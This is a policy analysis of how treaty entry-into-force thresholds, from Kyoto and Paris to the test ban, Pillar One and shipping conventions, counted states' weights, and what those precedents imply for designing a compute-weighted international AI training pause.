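Russia's target under the Protocol was to keep its emissions at the 1990 level. Its emissions had already fallen well below that, so it would have a large surplus of allowances that it could sell to countries struggling to meet their own targets. The allowances would be worthless under the Protocol unless it entered into force, which gave Russia a reason of its own to join. Russia had won this target in 1997, when it had no veto, so the surplus was not given in exchange for ratifying.

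The American refusal raised Russia's bargaining power by giving it a veto over the treaty, but it probably also cut the value of those allowances. The United States had accepted a 7% reduction while its emissions were rising, so it would have been the obvious buyer.

In July 2001, four months after the American rejection, governments meeting in Bonn agreed to let countries count some of the carbon absorbed by their forests toward their targets. Russia stood to benefit because its forests are vast. The timing is consistent with a concession to Russia, whose ratification the others now needed. But Japan and Germany also had vetoes by then, and any country could use the rule, so the timing alone is weak evidence of a concession.

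A state in Russia's position can bargain for as long as the others want the treaty more than it does. Russia was indispensable for over three and a half years, but its interest in selling allowances limited how long it would want to wait. A country in a similar position over an AI pause could keep training models while it waited, and might prefer that the pause never took effect. Other treaties with frozen lists, such as the nuclear test ban, have remained blocked in this way.

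### Paris: the latest figures, whatever their year

Article 21 of the Paris Agreement of 12 December 2015 is a similar clause. The agreement was to take effect thirty days after at least 55 parties to the Framework Convention, accounting for "at least an estimated 55 per cent" of total global greenhouse gas emissions, had ratified or otherwise joined it. All countries have obligations under Paris, so every country needed a weight.

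| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emissions counted | carbon dioxide from industrialised countries | greenhouse gases from all countries |
| Year of the figures | 1990 | latest reported, ranging from 1990 to 2013 |
| Closing date for figures | 11 December 1997 | 12 December 2015 |
| Largest weight | United States, 36.1% | China, 20.09% |
| Time from adoption to meeting the threshold | six years and eleven months | under ten months |

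The secretariat again published the emission shares in the conference report. The table in UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21* (2015) uses each country's most recent figure as of the day of adoption, however old. The American figure is for 2013, the Chinese one for 2005 and the Indian one for 2000. Five countries, including Libya and Somalia, have no figure. According to a note, the total "does not represent an accurate estimate of global greenhouse gas emissions" and should be used only for Article 21.

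That limit made it easier for governments to accept poor data, because they could accept an outdated figure without conceding anything about their responsibility for warming or their future targets. The word "estimated" in the treaty also makes it harder to argue that the threshold requires exact measurement.

The table mixed data from different years, which reduced the weight of countries whose emissions had grown since they last reported. An article on the website Carbon Brief, *Paris Agreement on climate change to ‘enter into force’* (Yeo, 2016), compared the table with 2014 estimates from the Global Carbon Project, a research network. China's share was 20% in the table and 27% in the estimates, while the American share was 18% in the table and 15% in the estimates. Together the two countries counted for 38% of emissions in the table but about 42% in the estimates. The comparison is rough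 because the estimates cover only carbon dioxide, while the table includes other gases too.

Some entries in the table are implausible. Niue, a Pacific island with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants, is listed at 4.4 million tonnes a year. That is more than Malta and over 2,000 tonnes per person, so it is almost certainly a units error. Sierra Leone is listed at 365 million tonnes, more than Spain, which gives it a weight of 0.98%. The rule uses the figures governments communicated, whether or not they are plausible.

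A compute treaty that copied this rule would save time by using each government's most recently reported figures. But a country that expected its chip stock to grow, and wanted a smaller weight, could stop updating its figures before the closing date.

### Why Paris started quickly

As with Kyoto, no single country had a veto under the Paris table. China and the United States together had 37.98%, so if both had stayed out, any other state with more than 7.02% could have blocked the treaty. Russia, with 7.53%, would once again have been in that position. China and the United States instead joined together on 3 September 2016, and the treaty was able to enter into force before Russia ratified it. Two rivals can evidently arrange to join a treaty at the same time, although Paris did not require either of them to halt anything as valuable as frontier AI training.

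Because the weights were public, governments could work out which ratifications they still needed. To bring the agreement into force before the next climate conference opened in Marrakesh on 7 November and the American presidential election took place a day later, they needed enough instruments of ratification by about 7 October. Donald Trump had promised to leave the agreement, but a country could not complete its withdrawal until four years after entry into force.

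The Paris Agreement took effect sooner than climate negotiators had prepared for. UNFCCC's *Entry into force of the Paris Agreement*, an April 2016 note by the secretariat's lawyers, considered what would happen if the treaty took effect in 2017 or 2018, but not in 2016. The detailed rules were unfinished, and only countries that had ratified could vote on them. The note's solution was to open the first meeting of the parties and then suspend it until more states had joined. An early start would be harder to manage for an AI pause. If the rules on inspecting data centres were unfinished, members would have to stop training with no way of checking on one another.

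### Counting the European Union

By late September 2016, 61 parties with 47.79% of emissions had joined the Paris Agreement. India ratified it on 2 October and New Zealand on 4 October, bringing the total to 63 parties and 52.11% of emissions, according to IISD (2016), a sustainable development institute. The European Union was next, and nobody outside the UN seemed sure how much it would add to the share of emissions.

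The Union and its member states, of which there were then 28, are all parties to the Framework Convention and share responsibility for climate policy. Yeo (2016) explained in *When will the European Union ratify the Paris Agreement?* that EU lawyers had therefore advised the Union and its members to deposit their ratifications together, as they had done for Kyoto in 2002. That would have meant waiting for the slowest of 28 national procedures, and several governments did not expect to finish before 2017.

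On 30 September the environment ministers agreed that the Union would ratify the Paris Agreement at once. Members that had finished their national procedures could deposit their instruments of ratification alongside it, and the others would follow as soon as possible. Agence Europe's *Unanimous agreement at Council for EU to ratify Paris Agreement next week* reported that this was a first for a joint agreement and would not set a precedent. Only seven members were ready: Austria, France, Germany, Hungary, Malta, Portugal and Slovakia.

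The 28 members together had 12.08% of the weight, and the seven had 4.57%. *Could Europe come up short in the race to the Marrakesh climate*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, had assumed that the Union's ratification would represent about 12%. Harvey (2016), in *EU Environmental Ministers Approve Early Ratification of Paris Agreement*, described the effect on the count as uncertain. On 4 October the European Commission announced that the deposit would take the total past the threshold, but gave no percentage.

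A footnote to the Paris table states that the European Union's emissions do not count as additional to those of its members, and Kyoto's Article 25 has a similar rule for the instruments themselves. The footnote prevents anyone from counting German emissions twice, once for Germany and once for the Union. It does not settle whether a member's emissions count when the Union has ratified and that member has not. If Poland had not ratified, for example, the Union's deposit could bring in Poland's emissions, because the Union as a whole had consented, or it could leave them out until Poland ratified.

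On 5 October the Union and the seven members deposited their instruments, as did Bolivia, Canada and Nepal. The weights of these ten states add up to 6.71%:

52.11 + 6.71 = 58.82.

World Resources Institute's *Paris Agreement Clears Final Hurdle to Begin New Era of Global Climate* gave exactly that total for that day, with 74 parties. The Union's own instrument had added a party but no emissions. If it had added the emissions of all 28 members, the total would have been 66.33%.

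Both readings put the total above 55%, so no government had a reason to contest the choice. The Secretary-General's notice of the same day, United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2016), announced that the conditions had been met and that the treaty would enter into force on 4 November. It contains no percentage and no explanation of how the Union was counted.

The margin was smaller than it looks. If the Union and its seven members had waited, the other three deposits would have left the total at 54.25%. Sierra Leone's ratification, with its doubtful 0.98%, would then have been enough to bring the treaty into force. The Union's ratification alone would also have been enough if it counted for its members' shares. The Secretary-General would have had to choose between the two readings, and that choice could have changed the date of entry into force.

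An AI pause treaty open to the European Union would raise the same question about data centres in member states that had not yet ratified it. The drafters could settle it with one sentence stating that a member state's computing power counts only after that state has deposited its own instrument.

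## The nuclear test ban and the Pillar One tax convention: fixed lists that gave single states a veto

Russia gained its veto over the Kyoto Protocol only because other states refused to join. The nuclear test ban treaty, a convention on taxing multinationals and a Pacific trade agreement gave single states a veto from the start, and none of the three has taken effect. All three fixed in advance which states or shares would count. But a veto can have two different causes, so these cases don't by themselves show that freezing the weights in an AI pause would be a mistake.

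A state's veto comes from the frozen weight if its share was large enough on the baseline date but has since shrunk below the level a veto requires. Updating the figures would then remove the veto. If the state would have a veto on current figures too, the threshold is the cause, and only lowering it would help.

Some thresholds are too high for any set of weights. Among n states, the largest weight is at least 100/n per cent, so at least one state must have a veto whenever the threshold T satisfies

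T > 100 − 100/n.

With ten states, any threshold above 90% gives at least one state a veto, however the drafters measure the weights. A threshold of 100% gives a veto to every state with any weight.

### The test ban needs all 44

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 10 September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It will enter into force 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it. The Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva, negotiated the treaty. The 44 states are those of its members that had nuclear power or research reactors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The drafters used the conference's 1996 membership and the International Atomic Energy Agency's published lists of reactors. Because the annex names the states, the list does not change when a state builds its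 first reactor or closes its last.

A reactor is a rough sign that a state could make a bomb, as a large data centre is that it could train a frontier model. Using reactors as the criterion was also diplomatically convenient. Britain, China and Russia did not want to give up testing while India, Israel and Pakistan, which had stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, remained free to test. The reactor lists included those three without singling them out, because the lists also included countries such as Norway and Peru.

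The list, like a conditional AI pause, was meant to ensure that no state would have to stop while a rival carried on. Critics warned that a single government could keep the treaty from ever taking effect. India, which had announced it would not sign, also objected that the clause pressured it to accept a treaty it had rejected. The clause placed no legal obligation on India but let it prevent other states' obligations from taking effect. India then blocked agreement in the conference, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly.

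The critics have been right so far. *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012), from the US Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, counted 157 ratifications, including 36 of the required 44. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists 178, but only 35 of the required 44, so the treaty is further from taking effect even though total ratifications have risen by 21. The nine missing states are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

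The nuclear test ban treaty lost a ratification in November 2023, when Russia withdrew the one it had made in 2000. Russia remains a signatory and said it was putting itself on the same footing as the United States, which has signed but never ratified. The count of ratifications can therefore fall while a treaty is waiting to take effect. A conditional AI pause might stand at 74% of computing power, one small ratification short of its threshold, and lose a large member the next day. The drafters could forbid withdrawals during the waiting period, but governments might then delay ratifying, because they would be giving up their freedom to leave without knowing when the pause would begin.

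The deadlock comes from the treaty's requirement that all 44 listed states ratify. Updating the list would not remove any of the nine holdouts, since they all still have reactors. It would only give vetoes to newcomers to nuclear power such as Belarus. Changing the weights would not help either, because with 44 states, any threshold above 97.7% gives at least one of them a veto, however they are weighted.

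With a lower threshold, the treaty would have taken effect without the states that mattered most. If the drafters had required 33 of the 44, it would have been in force by 2012. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries known to have tested nuclear weapons since the treaty opened for signature, would all have been outside it. Britain, China and Russia had wanted the strict rule to prevent that.

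The treaty offers no way around the requirement. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* explains that if the treaty is not in force three years after opening for signature, a majority of the ratifying states may ask for a conference to examine how far the conditions have been met. These conferences can encourage ratification but cannot waive the requirement. States have held them every other year since 1999, according to Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021). The *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), for the September 2025 Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT, says the prospect of entry into force "remains unclear".

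The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna to build the monitoring system without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. The commission runs seismic stations and other detectors around the world, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. A similar commission for AI could start counting chips before a pause took effect. It would depend on what governments chose to show it, whereas a seismic station can detect a test in a country that has not signed the treaty.

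### Pillar One: 486 points for the United States

Pillar One is part of a tax reform negotiated in the Inclusive Framework, a group of more than 140 countries convened by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its main component, Amount A, would let countries tax part of a multinational's profit if it has customers there, even if it has no offices there. It would cover groups with revenue above €20 billion and profits above 10% of revenue. If a group had revenue of €100 billion and a profit of €30 billion, €20 billion of that profit would be above the 10% threshold, and its customers' countries could tax a quarter of that, or €5 billion. Countries that already tax those profits would have to give relief so that the company did not pay twice.

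The text published in October 2023, OECD's *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*, requires ratification by at least 30 states that together hold at least 600 points. An annex assigns the points:

| Jurisdiction | Points |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 486 |
| China | 94 |
| Hong Kong | 88 |
| France | 56 |
| United Kingdom | 49 |
| Japan | 47 |
| Germany | 45 |
| Switzerland | 34 |
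| Ireland | 21 |
| India, Netherlands, Spain | 15 each |
| South Korea | 11 |
| Belgium | 9 |
| Canada | 6 |
| Denmark | 4 |
| Mexico, Saudi Arabia | 2 each |
| All other jurisdictions | 0 |
| Total | 999 |
| Total without the United States | 513 |

If every country except the United States ratified, the total would still be 87 points short. China has no such veto, because the other countries would have enough points, 817, even without Hong Kong.

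Each jurisdiction's points are its share, in thousandths, of the parent companies of the groups the convention covers, according to OECD Pillars' *OECD Releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention*. The points total 999, presumably because of rounding. Every covered group counts equally, so a giant technology company adds no more to its country's points than a firm that barely meets the criteria. The equivalent for AI would be to count frontier developers instead of their chips.

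The annex prints the points without the list of companies behind them. All the figures match whole numbers out of 467, with 227 for the United States, 44 for China and one for Mexico. Since only about a hundred groups were expected to qualify at a time, the OECD probably pooled several years of accounts. A government that disputed its points could not check them from the annex alone, so a treaty that fixed compute weights would do better to publish the underlying data.

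The convention is clearer about territories than the Paris Agreement was about the European Union. Hong Kong's points are added to China's if China has declared that the convention applies there, and otherwise they do not count.

The points stay fixed until the convention is in force. Its Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all member states, must then update them for the review of the convention that begins after seven years, and later every five years. If a member withdraws and the remaining members have fewer than 550 points on the updated figures, the convention ends. On the original figures, the United States could end it by withdrawing, even if every other country had joined. No member may give notice of withdrawal in the first five years.

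An AI pause could copy Pillar One's use of a lower threshold for ending than for starting. If the pause began at 75% coverage and ended only when a withdrawal left less than 65%, small changes in the figures would not switch it on and off. But the Pillar One rule responds only to withdrawals, and a pause is more likely to lose coverage because outsiders build more data centres than because a member leaves.

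Once the states that had ratified held 600 points, they would meet to decide whether and when the convention would take effect, taking into account which countries had joined and whether they produced about 60% of the world's economic output. A decision would need a simple majority of those states, and that majority would also have to hold 600 points, so the United States would have a second veto. If the states could not agree, they would meet again every six months.

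A vote like this could correct for an outdated table, because members could refuse to start if the frozen points were no longer accurate. In an AI pause, it would also let any government with a blocking weight ratify, take credit for ratifying, and then vote to delay the pause so that training could continue for another six months.

Updating the figures would probably not remove the American veto. If the number of qualifying groups elsewhere stayed the same, the number of American ones would have to fall by about 30% before the other countries could reach 60% without the United States. Such a fall is unlikely, given how much the large American technology companies have grown. Lowering the threshold to 513 points would remove the veto, but the convention could then take effect without the country that is home to almost half the companies and would have to give much of the tax relief.

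The points cannot yet be blamed for the convention's failure, because no state has been able to sign it. The Inclusive Framework decides by consensus, and one member objected when negotiators submitted a revised text for adoption in June 2024, according to the accounting firm EY (2025). If a text needs unanimous approval before it can open for signature, every negotiator has a veto, whatever the entry-into-force clause provides.

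The delay had already upset a related bargain. The OECD's *Outcome Statement on the Two-Pillar Solution* (2023) sets out a July 2023 agreement to hold off new taxes on digital services if 30 states, together home to 60% of the parent companies, signed the convention by the end of the year. The condition failed because the text was not ready to sign by then. Governments that make an AI pause depend on signatures should first be sure that the text will be ready in time.

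American support has also weakened. Ratification would take a two-thirds majority in the Senate, so 34 of its 100 members could block the convention. On 20 January 2025 the White House announced that the OECD tax deal had "no force or effect in the United States" without an act of Congress, according to the law firm Proskauer's summary, *Trump Administration Disavows the OECD Global Tax Deal*.

In 2026 governments began discussing digital taxation again, but they did not return to ratifying the Pillar One convention. EY's *OECD releases 'Secretary-General Tax Report' ahead of G20 Finance Ministers* (2026) describes an April plan, with no timeline, to review past work and ask how countries' priorities had changed. The G7 countries expect a progress report by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026). Some of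 the subject may move to a separate United Nations tax convention. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) reports that this convention is under negotiation, along with a protocol on cross-border services, including digital ones.

### The Trans-Pacific Partnership and its replacement

Twelve countries around the Pacific signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in February 2016. Under Article 30.5, reproduced in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, it would take effect 60 days after all twelve had completed their domestic procedures. If they had not all done so within two years, six would be enough, provided those six accounted for at least 85% of the twelve countries' combined gross domestic product (GDP) in 2013.

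A footnote in DFAT's *Chapter 30*, the Australian foreign ministry's copy of the text, specifies International Monetary Fund data in current US dollars. That prevents an argument over method, because adjusting for local prices would have given poorer members such as Vietnam more weight. But the footnote does not name an edition, and the Fund revises its figures for past years, so the numbers could still change slightly even though the year was fixed. The Kyoto Protocol had avoided this problem by using only figures reported before its adoption.

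Six months before the signing, Inside Trade's *TPP Countries Move Toward Japanese Proposal On Entry Into Force* (2015) reported that Japan had proposed the 85% rule and that the negotiators knew it could not be met without both the United States and Japan. The United States had about 60% of the combined GDP and Japan a little under 20%, and any country with more than 15% could block the agreement. The rule meant that neither would have to open its markets unless the other did too.

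President Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, which left the other eleven states with about 40% of the group's GDP. The obstacle was a high threshold, 85%, in a group that one economy dominated. Using the latest GDP figures would have made no difference, because the American share would have had to fall from 60% to 15%. Equal weights of one-twelfth each would have given no state a veto, but they would have defeated the purpose of measuring economic size.

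The eleven remaining countries signed a new agreement, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, in March 2018. It kept most of the old text but dropped the GDP condition and required ratification by only six signatories, or by half of them if that was fewer. Australia became the sixth on 31 October, and the agreement took effect on 30 December 2018, less than two years after the American withdrawal.

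They could do this because lower tariffs among eleven countries, like partial cuts in emissions, are worth having even if a large country stays out. An AI pause would be much less worthwhile in that case.

The original agreement's fallback may be a more useful model for a pause. The agreement required everyone to join at first, but after two years it could take effect with fewer members. The test ban treaty has no such provision. A pause could require the participation of states with 90% of the world's computing power in its first year and 80% afterwards. A state with 15% would then have a veto for only a year, although one with 25% would keep it. Cautious governments would have to accept from the outset that the pause might begin with a fifth of the world's computing power outside it.

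## The Ballast Water Convention: a threshold measured against changing tonnage

The climate treaties, the test ban and the tax convention base their counts on lists or shares that negotiators fixed in advance. Shipping treaties often instead use the size of the world's merchant fleet at the time of the count. One of them, the Ballast Water Management Convention, was within one percentage point of its threshold for more than nine months in 2015 and 2016.

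Ships take on ballast water to stay stable and release it in other ports, along with whatever lives in it. The zebra mussel, which blocks water pipes, spread this way from the Black Sea to western Europe and North America. Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the convention in February 2004 to make ships manage their ballast water. It would enter into force 12 months after ratification by at least 30 states that together had at least 35% of the gross tonnage of the world's merchant fleet.

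Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, not its weight. Each ship counts towards the state where its owner has registered it and whose flag it flies, which is often not the state where the owner lives. With a threshold of 35%, a state would have needed more than 65% of the tonnage to hold a veto. Panama, which has the largest fleet, had about 18%.

### Who counts the ships

The IMO gets its tonnage figures from a commercial data company, IHS Maritime & Trade. According to IMO (2015), the company normally supplies them twice a year. The IMO uses the 31 December figures for treaties and the 30 June figures to calculate members' dues, which depend partly on fleet size. Governments have until 31 October to confirm their tonnage for the dues, but the IMO's deadlines are so tight that the company sometimes cannot verify the figures before supplying them.

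The IMO's Secretary-General is the depositary for the organisation's treaties and also acts as a certifying body, because he determines when a tonnage condition has been met. The UN Secretary-General has preferred to rely on others for certification. Registered tonnage was a familiar measure by 2004, although governments had gone to court in 1960 over whether it identified the largest ship-owning nations.

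### The count from November 2015 to October 2016

These are the totals published at each stage:

| Date | Event | States | Share of world tonnage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early November 2015 | before the new ratifications | 44 | about 32.8% |
| 23 November 2015 | Morocco joins | 45 | 32.93% |
| 24 and 26 November 2015 | Indonesia and Ghana join | 47 | awaiting verification |
| January 2016 | provisional result of the recheck | 47 | at most 34.56% |
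| Early 2016 | final result, for 31 December 2015 | 47 | 34.35% |
| 8 March 2016 | Fiji joins, a day after Belgium | 49 | 34.82% |
| 10 June 2016 | Peru joins, two weeks after St Lucia | 51 | 34.87% |
| 8 September 2016 | Finland joins | 52 | 35.1441% |
| 19 October 2016 | Panama joins | 53 | 53.28% |

The dates when states joined come from the United Nations treaty record, *International Convention for the control and management of ship's ballast water* (2018). The starting figure comes from a CNSS shipping news report, *Indonesia signs BWM Convention, bringing entry into force 'very close'* (2015).

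When Indonesia joined, then Secretary-General Koji Sekimizu announced that the convention would enter into force on 24 November 2016 if Indonesia's fleet made up the missing 2.07 percentage points, according to Seatrade Maritime's *Another BWM sign-up at IMO Assembly, where new secretary-general confirmed* (2015). An IMO spokesperson told the same publication that checks on the fleet's exact size would produce a result that week, but they took until the new year.

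On 16 December the IMO sent its members the tonnage figures for their dues, and these suggested that the total had just passed 35%. Seatrade Maritime (2015) reported that industry sources put the margin at 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points. Two ships of 150,000 gross tons each, the size of a large container ship, would have accounted for that margin. But some of the figures were unverified, and the IMO knew that several parties' fleets had grown or shrunk since June.

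Sekimizu therefore asked for a full check of the tonnage at the time of the three November deposits. The IMO also announced that it would neither correct the dues figures afterwards nor use them to decide whether the convention had entered into force. For several weeks, the only recent official figures indicated a result that the IMO would not treat as proven.

In January 2016, before the tonnage check was finished, the IMO said the November ratifications had not triggered the convention's entry into force. The IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* put the parties' share at 34.56% at most, which was enough to decide the matter because the threshold was 35%. The final figure was 34.35%, according to ECO Magazine. A certifier of computing power could likewise publish a range, since the exact total matters only if the range includes the threshold.

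The verified total was about two-thirds of a percentage point lower than the estimate from the dues figures. The difference was roughly 8 million gross tons, more than twenty times the apparent margin. Some of it may have been real change between June and December. Maritime Cyprus' *Ballast Water Convention to enter into force in 2017* (2016) attributes the difference to Indonesia's fleet, which turned out to be smaller than documented, while Seatrade Maritime's *Ballast water convention poised for adoption…again* (2016) describes a recalculation of several states' tonnage. Merchant ships are easier to count than AI chips because they are large and registered by name, so an early estimate of the world's AI chips would probably contain much bigger errors.

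Sekimizu had made his first announcement conditional, so the IMO had no formal notice to withdraw, unlike the United Nations after it miscounted the instruments for the 1930 statelessness protocol. The law firm Ashfords called the review unprecedented. Governments appear to have accepted its outcome, perhaps because the IMO itself had ordered the review and the result only meant waiting for another ratification.

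### How the total moved between ratifications

The IMO then began recalculating the tonnage every month, and the total kept changing between ratifications. It was 34.82% when Fiji joined in March. By June it had fallen to 34.81%, even though St Lucia had also joined, and Peru's 0.06% then raised it to 34.87%, according to CNSS's *BWM Convention still 0.13% short in tonnage terms as Peru accedes* (2016).

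The movement before Finland joined was larger. Splash247's *Finland signs Ballast Water Management Convention, will enter into force in 2017* (2016) gives Finland's share as 0.14%. Added to the June total, that makes

34.87 + 0.14 = 35.01.

The total in IMO (2016) was 35.1441%, so the fleets of the existing parties must have gained about 0.13 points over the summer. In the autumn, IMO (2016) put Panama's share at 18.02% and the new total at 53.28%, which leaves 35.26% for the other 52 parties. Their share had grown by about another 0.12 points in six weeks, although no state other than Panama had joined.

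An owner can produce such a change by re-registering a ship. Moving a ship from a non-party's flag to a party's raises the parties' total tonnage, and the reverse move lowers it. Owners do this readily, and Offshore Energy's *Global ship recycling rules go live with Hong Kong Convention* notes that some of the ships scrapped in 2024 had changed flag beforehand. New ships and scrapping also alter the shares, and the IMO did not publish how much each contributed in 2016.

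The world fleet measured about 1.2 billion gross tons at the end of 2015, so the 0.13 percentage points missing in June equaled about 1.6 million gross tons, or ten or eleven large container ships. A few shipping companies could have closed or widened the gap by changing their ships' flags. There is no sign that any did so on purpose, but if the count for an AI pause were that close, a company that wanted to delay the pause might move chips out of the ratifying countries.

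Finland's ratification may not have been necessary. Subtracting its 0.14% from 35.1441% leaves the other 51 parties with about 35.00%. Because the 0.14% is rounded, their true share could have been anywhere from 34.999% to 35.009%. If it was at least 35%, the threshold had already been reached, on a day when no government deposited anything. The IMO would then have had to choose a starting date without a ratification to tie it to. Finland's deposit on 8 September provided an obvious date, and the convention entered into force exactly a year later.

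Finland did not know in advance what effect its ratification would have. PortNews reported that the country's transport ministry expected an IMO calculation in September to determine when the convention would take effect. Under the Kyoto or Paris tables, a ministry could have worked out the effect by adding its country's figure to the published total.

### Shipowners and equipment makers

Most ships would need an onboard system to treat their ballast water, and the deadline for fitting it depended on the date of entry into force. Under amendments that the IMO had drafted by September 2016, new ships would need one if construction began on or after 8 September 2017. Existing ships would need one by their first renewal survey after that date for the oil pollution certificate, according to *IMO’s BWM Convention to Enter Into Force on 8 September 2017* (2016), a notice from ABS, a company that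 certifies ships.

These surveys can be up to five years apart, so a small change in the count could have large consequences for an individual owner. If the convention had entered into force in November 2016, as Sekimizu first announced, the same rule would have required a ship due for its survey in March 2017 to have a treatment system by then. With a start in September 2017, the owner could have waited until the next survey, perhaps in 2022.

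The delay postponed demand for equipment makers. When the condition seemed to have been met in November 2015, Seatrade Maritime wrote that confirmation was coming "not a moment too soon" for suppliers of treatment systems and for shipyards that would have to schedule a huge number of installations. During the recheck, the IMO urged owners to install equipment without waiting for the result. But owners also worried about whether the authorities would approve the systems they bought. IMCA (2016), an association of marine contractors, pointed out that in September 2016 governments had not yet finalised revised guidelines for approving them. Owners risked choosing the wrong system if they bought early, and the uncertain date gave them another reason to wait.

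Marine Link's *Over the Finnish Line* (2016) observed that, even after 12 years of waiting, the convention's entry into force could come too soon for some owners. Confirming that the tonnage threshold had been met did not fix what owners had to do by when, and the timetable later slipped again. According to the law firm Thommessen, existing ships eventually had until their first renewal survey after 8 September 2019, and all ships had to comply by 8 September 2024.

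An AI developer planning a training run of several months would face a similar problem. Shipowners had at least a year between the final count and the convention's entry into force. But if a pause took effect 30 days after the count, a correction of a fraction of a percentage point could decide whether the developer was allowed to finish the run.

### The liner code's named table

An earlier shipping treaty avoided this uncertainty by using fixed tonnage figures. The 1974 Convention on a Code of Conduct for Liner Conferences regulates groups of shipping companies that run regular services on a route and charge common rates. To enter into force, it needed at least 24 states with 25% of world tonnage, as listed in the source named in Article 49, table 2 of *Lloyd's Register of Shipping – Statistical Tables 1973*. Only general cargo ships and container ships count, because liner companies use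 those types.

The negotiators also published each country's weight in UNCTAD's *Final Act (including the Convention and resolutions) and tonnage requirements* (1975). The table covers 72,694,191 tons as of 1 July 1973, so the states that joined needed a quarter of that, or 18,173,548 tons combined.

Even this table involved some judgement. Article 49 excludes the American reserve fleet and the ships on the Great Lakes, which the Lloyd's Register table had included. Lloyd's Register sent the corrections by letter three days before the conference adopted the treaty. It only estimated the reserve fleet, at 2.5 million tons, which was large compared with the 3.9 million tons that the final table gives the United States. But an error would have had little effect on the threshold, which would have risen by only 125,000 tons if the reserve fleet had really measured 2 million tons.

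The treatment of Taiwan was less clear. The table separately lists 1,137,797 tons for the People's Republic of China and 691,117 for Taiwan, whose tonnage was less than 1% of the total. A note cites the General Assembly resolution that recognised Beijing as China's only legitimate representative, but doesn't specify whether Taiwan's tonnage should count when Beijing joins. A table of computing power would need an explicit rule, such as the one for Hong Kong in the Pillar One tax convention.

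The United Nations' *Convention on a Code of Conduct for Liner Conferences* (1983) records that the threshold was reached on 6 April 1983, when West Germany and the Netherlands joined, and that the code entered into force six months later. The two countries held 4.9% and 2.9% of the tonnage in the table, whose figures were almost ten years old by then. Container ships made up only 8% of that tonnage, but they had been taking over the liner trade since the date of the figures.

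If the code was not in force after five years, a third of the states entitled to join could request a conference to review and amend it, subject to the General Assembly's approval. Such a conference could have replaced an outdated table, whereas the conferences on the nuclear test ban can only encourage more states to ratify. An AI pause with a frozen baseline could include a similar clause, though five years would be far too long to wait.

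### The Hong Kong convention's agreed method

The Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling, which IMO members adopted in May 2009, uses current figures but has an agreed method for the hardest part of the count. It would enter into force 24 months after three conditions were met: at least 15 states had joined, they had at least 40% of the world's gross tonnage, and their capacity to recycle ships equaled at least 3% of their combined fleets.

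Recycling capacity could have been hard to agree on, because a yard's output varies from year to year. The treaty defines it as a state's highest annual recycling volume in the preceding ten years, but does not name a source for the data. The negotiators asked the IMO's environment committee to work out a procedure, and the committee adopted one on 17 July 2009. IMO's *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry-into-force conditions* (2009) directs the Secretary-General to a specific table in the annual *World Casualty Statistics*. He takes each state's highest annual figure from the past ten years and adds these figures together. If a state recycled 5 million gross tons in one year and less in each of the other nine, it counts for 5 million.

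Taking the best year makes the count hard to manipulate, because a state cannot lower its weight by closing its yards for a year. But a state whose industry has collapsed keeps its old weight for up to a decade. A similar rule for AI could use each country's highest recorded computing power over the past two years, so a government couldn't reduce its weight by switching off or exporting chips just before the count.

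The IMO secretariat also published what the conditions required in practice. According to its note *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry into force conditions* (2014), the parties would need 449,059,784 gross tons of shipping and 13,471,794 of recycling capacity between April 2014 and April 2015. The secretariat also invited states that doubted their recycling figures to send the data company a list of ships for cross-checking, so errors could be found years before they might affect the result.

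The required tonnage rose as the world fleet grew. The IMO secretariat's *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry-into-force conditions* (2021) puts 40% of the world fleet at 417 million gross tons in 2011 and 574 million in 2020. The 17 states that had joined by September 2021 had 427 million, enough to meet the 2011 target but only 29.77% of the 2020 fleet.

The third condition required an amount of recycling capacity that depended on the size of the members' fleets. In 2021 the 17 member states needed 12.8 million gross tons of capacity and had 13.95 million. If their fleets had made up 40% of the world fleet, they would have needed 17.2 million. By joining, a country with many ships and no recycling yards could therefore bring the treaty closer to meeting its tonnage condition but further from meeting its recycling condition. The states met all the conditions in June 2023,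 and the convention entered into force on 26 June 2025 (Schuler, 2025, *Hong Kong Convention Enters Into Force*).

### Accuracy and certainty

When the baseline is kept current, a 35% threshold means that the treaty covers about 35% of the existing fleet when it takes effect. The liner code's threshold ensured coverage of only 25% of the fleet as it stood in 1973. The difference would matter more for an AI pause, because the world's stock of AI chips grows much faster than the merchant fleet, which grew 3.6% a year between 2011 and 2020.

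Fast growth also makes a live total less stable. Suppose the states that have ratified a pause hold 76% of the world's chips and the threshold is 75%. If the other states increase their stock by 6% while the members' stock stays the same, the members' share falls to 74.9%. Outsiders could therefore keep the pause from starting by building data centres, and the certifying body would need figures accurate to within a percentage point to tell whether the threshold was still met.

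In the Hong Kong notes, each year's figures set the target until the next ones appeared. A pause treaty could adopt a similar compromise by using a table of weights that a certifying body updated every three months, with only new ratifications changing the total between updates. Governments would know in advance what each ratification would add, and the weights would never be more than a few months out of date. A new table might push the total past the threshold without a new ratification, so the treaty would have to specify whether the pause could start on the day of publication or only when another state ratified.

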